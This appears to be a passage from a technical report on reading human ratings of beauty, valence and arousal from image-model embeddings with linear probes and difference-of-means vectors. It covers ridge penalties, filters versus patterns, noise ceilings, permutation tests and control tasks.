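var(t) = p(1 − p), so h = m₁ − m₀

With labels of +1 and −1, h is half as long and has the same direction.

The covariance is an average of the activations, with each photograph weighted by how far its rating is from the mean, so a photograph with exactly the mean rating contributes nothing. An example with four photographs and two-dimensional activations shows how much this weighting can matter.

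| Rating | Activation |
|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 2) |
| 3 | (1, 0) |
| 5 | (1, 4) |
| 7 | (2, 2) |

The covariance formula gives (0.3, 0.2). A median split gives (1, 2), because the two middle photographs differ a lot in the second dimension and count as much as the outer two. Using only the lowest-rated and highest-rated photographs gives (2, 0). If every dimension changed linearly with the rating, all three methods would converge to the same direction given enough photographs. The directions can differ when there are few photographs or when a dimension changes mainly at one end of the scale.

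### Filters and patterns

Fitting a probe selects the weights that best predict the rating. A dimension that doesn't change with the rating can still get a large weight if it helps cancel noise in another dimension. In the mean difference, that dimension's entry would be zero apart from sampling error, because each entry is the difference between the group means in one dimension.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues drew this distinction for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). They call the weights that extract a signal a *filter*, and the way the signal appears in the measurements a *pattern*. Pahde and colleagues apply these terms to concept vectors, where a classifier's weights are a filter and the covariance vector is a pattern.

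*Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a brain-imaging study, gives an extreme example of a linear model assigning weight to a measurement unrelated to what it predicts. One measurement equals the behaviour of interest minus some noise, and another equals the noise alone. Adding them predicts the behaviour perfectly, so the model gives both a weight of 1.

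A less extreme case is an encoder with two dimensions. The first rises with both the beauty and the brightness of a photograph, and the second rises only with brightness, which is unrelated to beauty. Half the photographs are beautiful and half are plain. Within each group, both dimensions are normally distributed with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Beautiful photographs average 1 higher than plain ones in the first dimension and the same in the second, so the mean difference is (1, 0).

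The weights that separate two such groups best are w = Σ⁻¹(m₁ − m₀), where Σ is the table of variances and covariances within a group. Here Σ has 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere, which gives

w = (1, −0.8) / 0.36 ≈ (2.78, −2.22)

This direction is 39 degrees from the mean difference. We can compare how well the two directions separate the groups by dividing the gap between the groups' average scores by the standard deviation of the scores within a group. Psychologists call this ratio d′ (d-prime).

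- The mean difference uses the first dimension alone. The gap is 1 and the standard deviation is 1, so d′ is 1.00. A cut-off halfway between the groups classifies about 69% of photographs correctly.
- The weights are proportional to (1, −0.8), so they subtract 0.8 times the second dimension from the first. The gap is still 1, but the variance falls to 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36 and the standard deviation to 0.6. So d′ is 1.67, and accuracy rises to about 80%.

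The probe predicts better because it uses the second dimension to remove the effect of brightness from the first. The two groups have the same average in the second dimension, which on its own classifies photographs no better than chance. The probe's negative weight on that dimension therefore doesn't mean that beautiful photographs have low values there.

The two directions coincide when the dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variances, or when the mean difference lies along one of the main axes of variation within the groups. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly for real embeddings.

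### Converting weights to a pattern

Haufe and colleagues also showed how to get a pattern from a filter. Multiply the weights by the covariance table of the activations, then divide by the variance of the scores that the weights produce:

pattern = Σₐw / var(w·a)

Here Σₐ is the covariance table over all the photographs. The conversion gives the same covariance formula, with the probe's scores in place of the human ratings. In the two-dimensional example, it removes the −2.22 and returns a vector proportional to (1, 0). For ordinary least squares, the conversion always recovers the direction of the covariance vector, but for ridge regression it recovers a version of that vector whose component along each main axis of variation is shrunk by the factor s²/(s² + α) from the previous section.

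Neuroscientists often use this conversion before they interpret a decoder. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses it to find which areas of the cortex contributed to a speech decoder's output. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* also converts the weights but interprets only the size of each entry, because arbitrary choices, such as which class counts as positive, can still affect the sign.

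Filters and patterns also respond differently to a change of scale. Pahde and colleagues prove that multiplying one dimension by 1,000 multiplies its entry in the covariance vector by 1,000, but divides its weight in an unpenalised logistic regression by 1,000. So if we standardise the activations first, we convert back to the original activation space by dividing a probe's weights by the standard deviations, but multiplying a covariance vector by them.

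A pattern can still contain confounds. The proof that extra noise leaves the covariance vector unchanged on average holds only when the noise is unrelated to the label. If most of the beautiful photographs are landscapes, the mean difference captures sky and water as well as beauty.

### The ridge penalty connects the two

Ridge regression can produce either direction, depending on the penalty. Take the ridge weights from the previous section, fitted to centred activations and ratings (each with its mean subtracted). Multiplying them by α changes their length but not their direction:

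αw = (XᵀX/α + I)⁻¹Xᵀy

As α grows, XᵀX/α shrinks towards zero and the right-hand side approaches Xᵀy, which is the covariance vector times the number of photographs. So ridge probes lie on a scale between ordinary least squares and the covariance vector.

In the two-dimensional example, with plenty of data, the ridge direction is proportional to (1 + λ, −0.8), where λ is the penalty divided by the number of photographs.

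| λ | Direction, scaled | Angle from the mean difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.80) | 39° | 80% |
| 1 | (1, −0.40) | 22° | 76% |
| 3 | (1, −0.20) | 11° | 72% |
| 9 | (1, −0.08) | 5° | 70% |
| No upper limit | (1, 0) | 0° | 69% |

A large penalty also pulls every predicted rating towards the average, but this doesn't affect the ranking, and rescaling the scores corrects it.

The penalty has to be much larger than the largest s² before the direction gets close to the limit. For 200 photographs with 768 standardised dimensions, the values of s² add up to 153,600 over at most 199 axes, or about 770 on average. The largest is usually many times that, so a penalty of 1,000 would still leave the direction well short of the limit. Standardising also changes the limit. When we convert the limiting weights back to the original space, each is the covariance divided by the variance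 of that dimension, rather than the covariance alone. Centring without standardising avoids this.

When we choose a penalty by cross-validation, we therefore also choose how far to move from the covariance direction towards least squares. A small penalty looks best in the table because we assumed there that we know the correlation exactly. With real data we have to estimate it, and a 768-dimensional covariance matrix has 295,296 separate entries. If a correlation appears by chance in a few dozen photographs, the probe subtracts the wrong amount of the wrong dimension, which adds noise. The mean difference requires only two averages per dimension, so it can predict better when few photographs have been rated.

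### Two extreme images

Sonthalia and colleagues tested how well a direction works when it is computed from very few images. They took images from the lowest and highest ends of a labelled training set, averaged the embeddings at each end and used the normalised difference between the two averages as the direction. This imitates a user who has no ratings but can find clear examples of each extreme with a web search. They compared this method with a linear regression fitted to the same number of labelled images, which were not chosen for being extreme.

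The clearest result was for age on Adience, a set of face photographs sorted into eight age groups. Two extreme images gave a rank correlation of about 0.75 with the true age order, averaged over encoders, while regression on the same number of labelled images gave about 0. The extreme images did as well as regression or better up to roughly 1,000 training samples, after which regression did better.

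The figure of 0.75 shouldn't be assumed to hold for aesthetic ratings, because age is a fact about the person in the photograph rather than a rating of taste or feeling. Very young and very old faces also have obvious visual differences that an encoder is very likely to capture. It may be harder to find two photographs that differ as clearly in beauty and in little else.

The result also depends more on the choice of examples than on the formula. With only two photographs, ridge regression on centred activations gives exactly the direction of their difference, whatever the penalty, so a ridge probe fitted to the two extreme images would have ranked faces just as well. The regression on labelled images did badly at least partly because two randomly chosen faces may be close in age and differ mainly in pose or lighting. Sonthalia and colleagues also fitted it by gradient descent instead of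 the ridge formula, which may have hurt it further with so few images.

### Which direction matches the concept?

Accuracy on new items can't show which vector better describes a concept, because a filter may score higher by cancelling noise. Pahde and colleagues therefore made data for which they could compute the true direction. They stamped a date on some photographs of skin lesions, brightened some X-rays of hands, and changed single body parts on computer-generated birds. For each picture, the true direction is the network's activation for the edited version minus its activation for the unedited one.

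They then compared the covariance vector with the weights of a support vector machine, the linear classifier that researchers most often use for concept vectors. In VGG16, an image classifier, the covariance vector was closer to the true direction at all 13 convolutional layers and for all three sets of pictures. The classifier's weights were better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it. Both results are as expected from the two-dimensional example. Rescaling the activations before fitting brought the classifier's weights closer to the true direction, but the covariance vector was still closer.

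The choice of vector also affects Kim and colleagues' test of how a network's output responds to a small step along a concept vector. Pahde and colleagues built a two-dimensional classifier whose output did not depend on a certain concept. With the covariance vector, the test correctly gave zero. With a classifier's weights, it gave a positive or negative sensitivity, depending on the direction of the unrelated noise. In the bird pictures, each species had one defining part, so the networks had to rely on that part. The covariance vector gave the strongest possible result for all three networks, but the classifiers' weights did so only for ResNet18.

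Pahde and colleagues still recommend a classifier's weights for deciding whether a concept is present, which favours a probe for predicting beauty ratings. The covariance vector is the safer choice for describing how activations change with beauty, or for deliberately changing those activations.

Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, compared the two kinds of vector by editing activations in three generative models. For each of six colours, they computed one vector from a probe and another, which they call a centroid vector, as the average for that colour minus the overall average. In each image token of 60 real photographs of coloured objects, they then replaced the component along the true colour's vector with an equal amount along another colour's vector. The table gives the share of 300 attempts in which the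 model reported the new colour.

| Vector | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL2.5 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Probe, reduced to main components | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
| Centroid | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |

The middle row uses probe vectors after a clean-up step that keeps only the main directions in which the probe vectors for different concepts vary. In a harder test with combinations such as "red square", the plain probes succeeded at most 2% of the time. The centroid vectors reached 78.1% in Qwen and 75.3% in Gemma, but only 35.9% in InternVL, where the cleaned-up probes did better at 46.8%.

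Savietto and colleagues conclude that probes learn shortcuts that separate the training images but don't match the directions that the model uses. The large gaps in Qwen and Gemma fit that explanation, but the formula wasn't the only difference between the probes and the centroids. The probes came from scenes with many shapes, while the centroids came from images with a single shape. The probes were also of an unusual type, in which one vector both weights the image tokens and scores them. A plain ridge probe fitted to the single-shape images might have done better. Colours are also much simpler than human ratings, so how the two methods compare for beauty or valence is still unknown.

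### AxBench

The largest comparison of these methods, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), uses text. It tested about a dozen methods on two sizes of the language model Gemma 2, with 500 concepts for each layer studied. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of which contained the concept. The methods included the difference of means, linear probes and *sparse autoencoders*, which are separate networks that learn, without labels, to rebuild activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

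Wu and colleagues found that methods that use the model's activations, such as the difference of means, were best at detecting a concept in new text. The test was hard because some texts without the concept used a related word in another sense. The difference of means can therefore also be competitive at prediction, even though it ignores correlations between dimensions, at least with 72 examples per group and thousands of dimensions.

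The ranking was different for steering, which means changing activations so that the model writes about a concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and fine-tuning the model came second. The difference of means was among the best methods for detecting a concept but fairly weak at steering, although it did better than sparse autoencoders at both tasks.

The poor result for sparse autoencoders depended partly on how Wu and colleagues selected the features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to concepts using labelled forum posts and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. Their autoencoders came close to the fine-tuning result, but not to prompting. A sparse autoencoder has two vectors for each feature, one for detecting the feature and one for rebuilding the activation from it. Citing Haufe and colleagues, Jørgensen and Hansen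 used the rebuilding vector as the feature's direction, because the detecting vector is a filter and may partly reflect other signals.

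## How are the scores checked against human ratings?

Most studies compare a probe's scores with the mean ratings of held-out photographs using one of these measures:

- *Pearson correlation* measures how close the pairs of scores and ratings lie to a straight line. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by a positive number, leaves it unchanged.
- *Spearman correlation* is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. It rewards the right order and ignores distances.
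- *Held-out R²* depends on the size of the errors, so the predictions also need the right average and the right spread.

Five photographs show how far these can diverge.

| Photograph | Mean human rating | Projection score | Score ÷ 4, plus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1.75 |
| B | 3 | 7 | 3.25 |
| C | 4 | 11 | 4.25 |
| D | 5 | 14 | 5.00 |
| E | 6 | 17 | 5.75 |

The projection scores put the photographs in the same order as the human ratings, so the Spearman correlation is 1. The Pearson correlation is 0.987. But if we treat the scores as predicted ratings, their squared errors add up to 268, compared with 10 for always guessing the mean rating of 4, so R² is 1 − 268/10 = −25.8. After rescaling, the squared errors add up to 0.25 and R² rises to 0.975, while both correlations stay the same. If photograph E had scored 57 instead of 17, the Spearman correlation would still be 1, but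 the Pearson correlation would drop to 0.84.

Even after the predictions are rescaled, R² cannot exceed the square of their Pearson correlation with the human ratings, which helps in comparing papers that report different measures. Yonekura and colleagues' R² of 0.865 for valence implies a correlation of at least about 0.93. Conwell and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.746 for beauty, which corresponds to an R² of at most 0.56.

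In real data too, a model's ratings can correlate highly with human ratings and still have large errors. When Nowicki and colleagues prompted generative models to rate joy on a seven-point scale, Gemini 3 Flash and a small InternVL model both correlated with the human means at 0.95, but Gemini's ratings were off by 0.66 points on average and InternVL's by 1.46. The two models are equally good for sorting pictures, but Gemini is the better choice for someone who needs the actual ratings, unless InternVL's scale is corrected first.

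### Calibrating a concept vector

A ridge probe predicts in rating units because we fit it to ratings, but a difference-of-means score is in the units of the activations. If one encoder's vectors are ten times as long as another's, its scores will be ten times as large, even if both order the photographs identically. So we need to *calibrate* these scores by finding the scale factor and constant that convert them to rating units. The simplest way is to regress the ratings on the scores for the fitting photographs, then apply that line to the held-out ones. This adds only two fitted numbers, so there is little risk of overfitting.

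Predicting ratings from a line through the two group averages, instead of a regression, exaggerates the differences between photographs. Such a line maps the average score of the beautiful group to that group's average rating, and does the same for the other group. Because we chose the groups by rating, their averages reflect how much the score changes with the rating, but to predict ratings we need to know how much the rating changes with the score. If scores and ratings correlate at 0.8 and the relation is linear, the line through the group averages is about 1.6 times too steep, and R² is 0.44 instead of 0.64.

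Calibration may also fail on a new picture set. If the new raters give higher scores, every prediction will be too low and R² will fall, even if the predictions rank the pictures as well as before. Reporting a correlation alongside R² is therefore useful.

### Reliability and the noise ceiling

The mean rating depends partly on who happened to take part, so even a perfect predictor couldn't correlate with it at 1. *Reliability* is the share of the variance in the mean ratings that doesn't come from this sampling noise. Researchers estimate it from *split-half* agreement, the correlation between the mean ratings of two random halves of the raters.

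Nowicki and colleagues give split-half figures for LAI-GAI, a library of 480 AI-generated pictures with 50 to 70 raters each. Agreement averages 0.93 over 18 rating scales, but for arousal it is only 0.69. Each half contains only half the raters, so 0.69 understates the reliability of the full mean. If we set the total variance of one half's averages to 1, then 0.69 of it is signal and 0.31 is noise. Averaging the two halves keeps the signal and halves the noise:

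reliability = 0.69 / (0.69 + 0.155) ≈ 0.82

This is the Spearman–Brown correction, usually written 2r/(1 + r). A predictor that matched the signal exactly would have a correlation with the noisy mean equal to the square root of the reliability, or about 0.90. That is the *noise ceiling* for arousal on these pictures. The same steps turn 0.93 into a ceiling of about 0.98.

Some picture sets publish only each picture's mean, standard deviation and number of raters. For one of these, the International Affective Picture System, Nowicki and colleagues estimated the noise from the standard deviations. If 60 people rate each picture and their ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the noise variance in each mean is 2²/60 ≈ 0.067. If the picture means have a variance of 1, their reliability is then 1 − 0.067 ≈ 0.93.

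Papers use different ceilings, and the choice can change how good a model looks. On LAI-GAI, Gemini 3 Flash's arousal ratings had a correlation of only 0.39 with the mean human ratings. The table compares that figure with three possible ceilings.

| Ceiling | Value | 0.39 as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Half the raters predicting the other half | 0.69 | 56% |
| A second group of the same size predicting the first | 0.82 | 48% |
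| A perfect predictor without noise | 0.90 | 43% |

A noise-free predictor could exceed the 0.69 figure, which Nowicki and colleagues wrongly describe as a bound on the alignment that any model can achieve. The corrected ceiling strengthens their conclusion that noisy ratings don't explain the models' poor results on arousal.

Conwell and colleagues work with variance instead. They square the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, then divide by the square of the corrected reliability. Even a perfect predictor's squared correlation could only reach the reliability itself, so dividing by the square of the reliability gives a higher result. The difference is negligible when raters agree closely. On their second picture set, where the reliability was 0.862, the average network explained 61% of the explainable variance by their formula, compared with 52% when dividing by the unsquared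 reliability.

Individual raters are a much lower benchmark. On that second set, the average network predicted the group's mean beauty ratings better than any individual respondent did, with a correlation of 0.671, but a perfect predictor could have reached about 0.93. One person's ratings contain that person's noise and particular taste, so a probe can outperform individuals and still be far from the ceiling.

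### Shuffled ratings and random directions

A *permutation test* checks whether a score could be due to chance. We shuffle the ratings among the photographs and repeat the analysis. If k of N shuffles give a score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1). For each shuffle, we should repeat every choice that used the ratings, including penalty and layer, or the test won't account for how much those choices inflate the score. Photographs of the same room should also keep similar ratings when we shuffle. Otherwise the shuffled probes can't benefit from near-duplicates as the real one did, and the p-value will be too small.

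With many rated objects, even a weak correlation can pass this test. *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* (Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg, 2025) fitted ridge probes to people's ratings of 1,000 objects on 229 attributes, such as how dangerous the object is. The probes used internal vectors of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that receives its text input through CLIP. With 2,500 shuffles per test, 99.74% of the probes on the generator's final vectors had a p-value below 0.05. The paper takes a low enough p-value to mean that the network has "a meaningful understanding" of the attribute. That claims too much, since a correlation of roughly 0.05 is significant with 1,000 objects. The test can rule out chance, but the size of the correlation shows how much a probe has recovered.

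Comparing a concept vector with *random directions* guards against a different mistake, crediting the vector with a correlation that many other directions would also produce. Suppose the best possible direction correlates with beauty at 0.8. If the embeddings vary equally along all 768 dimensions, a random direction will typically correlate at about 0.03, positive or negative. Real embeddings usually vary much more along some axes than others. If ten equally strong axes held all the variation, the typical correlation would be about 0.25, and some random directions would correlate considerably more strongly.

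When we compare a concept vector with random directions, we should use absolute correlations, because half of the random directions correlate negatively with the ratings. For a stricter baseline, we can divide the photographs into two random groups and subtract one group's average embedding from the other's, much as Kim and colleagues did with random pictures. These vectors tend to lie along the main axes of variation, as a real difference of means often does, so they are harder to beat than random directions.

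### Untrained encoders

Colour, contrast and layout can all affect the output of an encoder with random weights, and a probe may use them to predict the ratings. Fitting the same probe to an untrained copy of the encoder therefore guards against crediting the encoder's training with what the architecture and probe can do without it.

Sonthalia and colleagues ran this comparison for all their encoders. These are the average Spearman correlations for their two sets of aesthetic ratings and two head angles.

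| Label | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics, AVA | 0.156 | 0.653 |
| Aesthetics, KonIQ-10k | 0.435 | 0.761 |
| Head pitch (nodding) | 0.405 | 0.803 |
| Head roll (sideways tilt) | 0.151 | 0.218 |

On KonIQ-10k, untrained encoders reach more than half the correlation of trained ones, so a score of 0.45 there would be almost no evidence of what an encoder had learned. On AVA, the same score would be well above the untrained baseline.

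Conwell and colleagues compared 72 trained networks with untrained copies, and no untrained copy beat its trained counterpart at predicting ratings of beauty, valence or arousal. This shows that training matters for predicting these ratings, but not which learned properties the probe relies on.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A flexible probe can sometimes score well by recognising items and memorising their labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a test for this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, from 45 options, using the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random part of speech, so "cat" might be labelled an adverb in every sentence. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising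 its label.

*Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang mainly compared a linear probe to a small neural network with one hidden layer.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network can also learn nearly all the random labels, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. The linear probe can memorise many of the random labels too. Limiting it to ten internal dimensions lowered its accuracy on the random labels to 64.0% and reduced its accuracy on the real task by only 0.2 points.

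Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, and the probe can use it as a shortcut. An untrained version of the network was almost as accurate as the second layer, at 96.3%, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

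In a control task, a word has to keep the same random label every time it occurs. Barez and colleagues leave out this requirement when they describe a control task as random labels assigned to inputs. If each occurrence got a new label, no probe could predict the labels of new occurrences better than chance, however much it could memorise, and the control would be little more than a shuffle test.

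Photographs have no vocabulary, so a researcher needs some other unit that repeats, such as the type of scene. The researcher could assign one random beauty rating to all beaches, another to all offices, and so on. If a probe predicts these random ratings well on new photographs, it can attach an arbitrary number to each type of scene, so its success with real ratings may come largely from learning the average rating for each type. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this control to activations from successive positions in a model's written reasoning, with one random label per position. It also shuffles the real labels within each position as a second control. The equivalent for photographs would shuffle the beaches' ratings among the beaches, to check whether the probe can distinguish a beautiful beach from an ordinary one.

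### Do control tasks test the probe or the representation?

Hewitt and Liang asked whether a successful probe shows that the representation encodes grammar or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, call this a false dichotomy. If the aim is to measure how much information an embedding contains about a label, a probe that predicts the label better gives a better estimate, no matter how much it can memorise, and penalising a probe for its capacity would make the estimate worse.

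Their alternative keeps the labels but replaces each of the model's vectors with one that identifies only the word, not its context, and measures how much information about grammar is lost. The language model BERT gave higher estimates of part-of-speech information than this baseline in only five of eleven languages. For photographs, we could compare a probe on the full embedding with one that receives only the type of scene.

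Another objection is that control accuracy depends on the model's representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that learns a prompt for the model. The probe scored 74.48% on a control task with random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task, which would make it look unselective. But its control accuracy fell sharply when the model had random weights, so the representation must have supplied much of what the probe needed to learn the random labels.

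Both objections are reasons not to treat selectivity as a pure measure of what a model represents. They matter less when we only ask whether a *linear* function can predict the ratings, because that already fixes the type of probe. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that linear probes tend to be selective and non-linear ones do not. A control task is still useful for a linear probe with hundreds of weights, as long as we treat the result as describing the probe and the embedding together. It estimates how well this kind of probe could do with this embedding just by identifying the type of item.

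### Uncertainty over images, raters and layers

A score from 100 photographs is imprecise. If the measured correlation is 0.80, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86, compared with 0.78 to 0.82 for 900 photographs. Researchers often compute such intervals with the *bootstrap*. They draw a new set of the same size from the existing photographs, allowing repeats, recompute the score, and do this thousands of times. Nowicki and colleagues resampled the images 10,000 times.

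Resampling images shows how the score might change with other photographs of the same kind. Estimating how it might change with other raters requires resampling the raters, recomputing each photograph's mean rating and refitting the probe, which Conwell and colleagues did 1,000 times for their best networks. Their interval for the average beauty correlation across the 72 object-recognition networks, 0.736 to 0.755, describes variation between networks, so it doesn't show how much the result would change with new photographs or raters.

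Noise in the ceiling adds further uncertainty. For a small set of artworks on which raters agreed poorly, Conwell and colleagues estimate that the best version of CLIP explains 92% of the explainable variance, with an interval from 64% to 120%. The interval is wide because the ratings are noisy. No model can explain more than 100%, but dividing by the squared reliability can push the estimate above that, even for a predictor that is very good but imperfect.

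To compare two encoders, we should resample the same photographs for both and compute the difference between their scores in each resample. Hard photographs tend to lower both scores, so the difference may be clear even when the encoders' separate confidence intervals overlap.

Testing many layers and properties makes it more likely that some result will look significant by chance. Three properties at 24 layers make 72 tests, so we would expect three or four p-values below 0.05 even if none of the properties were predictable. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0007 here. Holm's method, which Conwell and colleagues used, is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/72, the next with 0.05/71 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

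These corrections also need enough shuffles to produce p-values below the corrected threshold. For Braunstein and colleagues' 229 attributes, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.0002, but the smallest p-value that 2,500 shuffles can produce is 0.0004. Neighbouring layers usually give similar scores, so it is better to record the best score across all layers in each shuffle and compare the real best score with these shuffled best scores.

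### When groups of raters disagree

These intervals don't show whether the average matches anyone's opinion. Suppose half the raters like ornate rooms, the other half like plain ones, and all of them like daylight. The preferences about ornament cancel out in the average, leaving only the preference for daylight. If ornament and daylight matter equally to everyone and are uncorrelated across the photographs, the two groups' ratings have a correlation of zero. Even if a probe predicted the overall average perfectly, its predictions would have a correlation of only 0.71 with each group's average.

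Split-half reliability doesn't reveal when two groups of raters disagree. Random halves contain roughly the same mix of both groups, so with enough raters the halves' average ratings agree almost perfectly and the noise ceiling is close to 1. To detect the disagreement, we have to compare the groups' averages directly and score the probe against each one. That requires ratings from individual people and some idea of which groups to compare.

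Conwell and colleagues refitted their probes to each respondent's own beauty ratings and found that some people's ratings were much easier to predict than others'. Averaged over networks, the correlation was 0.43 for a typical respondent, but it ranged from −0.08 to 0.67. Respondents whose ratings were closer to everyone else's were easier to predict (a correlation of 0.68 between the two), even though each respondent's probe was fitted to about the same number of photographs. The embeddings may capture widely shared taste better than unusual taste. The hard-to-predict respondents may also have rated less consistently, which a researcher could check by asking them to rate some of the photographs twice.

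## How well can human-rated properties be read from multimodal embeddings?

Linear probes predict average ratings of photographs well, and they usually do better with encoders trained with captions than with encoders trained on pictures alone. The results for sound are much weaker, but the main study of sound compared sounds with words instead of fitting a probe. The studies below use different items, scores and ceilings, so a higher number in one study doesn't mean its property is easier to read than a property in another, and comparisons within a study are safer.

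### Beauty, valence and arousal in photographs

Conwell and colleagues ran the widest survey, using two picture sets. The first, OASIS, has 900 photographs of people, animals, objects and scenes. Its arousal and valence ratings came from 822 people, and its beauty ratings from another 751. Each person saw about 225 photographs, so each photograph's beauty rating averages nearly 190 answers. The second set has 562 pictures of artworks, faces, landscapes and buildings, rated only for beauty.

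They tested 180 trained networks and untrained copies of 72 of them. They flattened each layer's activations into one list and, if the list was very long, compressed it to 5,830 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the distances between photographs. They then predicted each photograph's rating with a ridge probe fitted to all the others. Each network's score is the correlation at its best layer. Choosing the layer on the same photographs probably raises the scores slightly. The ridge penalty was 10,000 for every layer of every network, which may suit some networks better than others.

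The table shows averages for the 72 networks trained to recognise objects. The third column corrects the squared correlation for noise in the ratings, using the formula described earlier. The last column is the percentage of raters whose ratings matched the group average less closely than the average network's predictions did.

| Rating | Correlation | Explainable variance explained | Raters outperformed |
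|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal, OASIS | 0.688 | 51% | 78% |
| Valence, OASIS | 0.663 | 45% | 17% |
| Beauty, OASIS | 0.746 | 57% | 74% |
| Beauty, second set | 0.671 | 61% | 100% |

The last two columns measure different things. The networks predict arousal only slightly better than valence, but they outperform far more people on arousal because people agree much less about it. For valence, a typical person's ratings still predict the group's average better than a typical object-recognition network does.

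The averages include old networks that engineers no longer consider competitive. The best image-only network, a ConvNeXt trained on 14 million labelled pictures, explained 73% of the explainable variance, averaged over the four rows. The best version of CLIP explained 87%.

Accuracy also depends on what the pictures show. In OASIS, the average correlation was 0.756 for scenes and 0.608 for pictures of people. In the second set, it was 0.884 for faces and 0.451 for art. Much of the gap for art comes from disagreement among raters. One person's ratings of artworks correlated with everyone else's average at only 0.275, compared with 0.575 for landscapes. Disagreement can't explain all such gaps, because in OASIS valence was easier to predict for some kinds of picture than for others even where the noise ceilings were about equal.

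### From predicting feelings to explaining them

Conwell and colleagues also conclude that perception may shape people's feelings far more than many theories suggest. Psychologists disagree about how much of a feeling comes from changes in the body, from conscious interpretation and from perception itself. An image network has no body and does not deliberate, yet its activations predict most of the explainable variance in how people feel about pictures. Some theories also treat beauty as a product of thought, and valence and arousal as more basic. Since the networks predict all three, the researchers suggest that the gap between them may be smaller than these theories imply.

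"Most" is accurate for the best networks, but not for the average object-recognition network, which reaches only 45% on valence. This matters little, because one network that perceives without feeling is enough to support the argument.

A more serious problem is that the network only supplies an embedding of each picture, and the probe learns which embeddings go with which feelings from hundreds of human ratings. The result therefore shows that a network without feelings can supply good inputs for predicting them, but not that the network's own computations produce anything like a feeling.

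Accurate prediction also doesn't show how the feeling arises in people. Suppose photographs of graveyards make people sad because they think about death. A probe can still predict low valence if the network's embeddings distinguish graveyards from gardens. So a theory in which feelings follow from interpretation also predicts that probes will do well, as long as most people have similar thoughts about similar pictures.

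Averaging the ratings also favours the perceptual account, because personal associations, such as a beach photograph reminding one rater of a childhood holiday, largely cancel out over 190 raters. Probes fitted to individual raters were less accurate for valence (0.40 on average) and arousal (0.38), as they were for beauty, but part of that drop is due to noise in each person's ratings.

Conwell and colleagues tested whether the networks succeed because human labels taught them emotionally charged categories such as weapons or insects. They compared networks trained with labels to 22 trained on the same images without them. The average correlations were 0.685 with labels and 0.688 without. Labels are therefore unnecessary, but the researchers concede that a network may learn categories without labels.

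Their results are good evidence that how people feel on average about a picture depends heavily on its visible content, and that a network has to learn from many pictures before a linear probe can use that content. Showing that perception produces the feeling would require experiments on people, such as changing how they interpret a picture without changing the picture itself.

### Aesthetics compared with age and head angle

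Sonthalia and colleagues tested fewer encoders on a wider range of properties. Their seven encoders were image-only and CLIP versions of three architectures (ResNet50, ViT-B/32 and ConvNeXt), plus DINOv2. Their nine datasets cover age, crowd size, three head angles, the decade a photograph was taken, and what they call aesthetics.

Only the two aesthetics datasets, AVA and KonIQ-10k, contain the kind of human ratings this report covers, and only AVA is clearly about aesthetics. AVA has about 231,000 photographs for fitting and 4,692 for testing, rated from 1 to 10. KonIQ-10k has about 10,000 pictures rated from 1 to 100, but it was built for research on image quality, so a sharp, well-exposed photograph could score well even if nobody found it beautiful.

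Sonthalia and colleagues compared the linear readout with the untrained encoders discussed earlier, with a small two-layer neural network on the frozen embedding, and with *fine-tuning*, which retrains the encoder itself on the property. They did not use a noise ceiling based on rater agreement. The table gives average Spearman correlations over the seven encoders.

| Property | Untrained | Linear | Small neural network | Fine-tuned |
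|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics (AVA) | 0.156 | 0.653 | 0.692 | 0.693 |
| Image quality (KonIQ-10k) | 0.435 | 0.761 | 0.793 | 0.901 |
| Age (Adience) | 0.266 | 0.861 | 0.878 | 0.910 |
| Yaw (head turned left or right) | 0.078 | 0.434 | 0.597 | 0.967 |

For AVA, the linear probe achieves about 93% of the improvement that fine-tuning makes over the untrained score. Retraining the whole encoder on more than 200,000 ratings scored barely higher than training a small network on the frozen embedding. The linear probe came close to the full result with about 8,000 ratings for CLIP's ConvNeXt and about 16,000 for its ViT-B/32.

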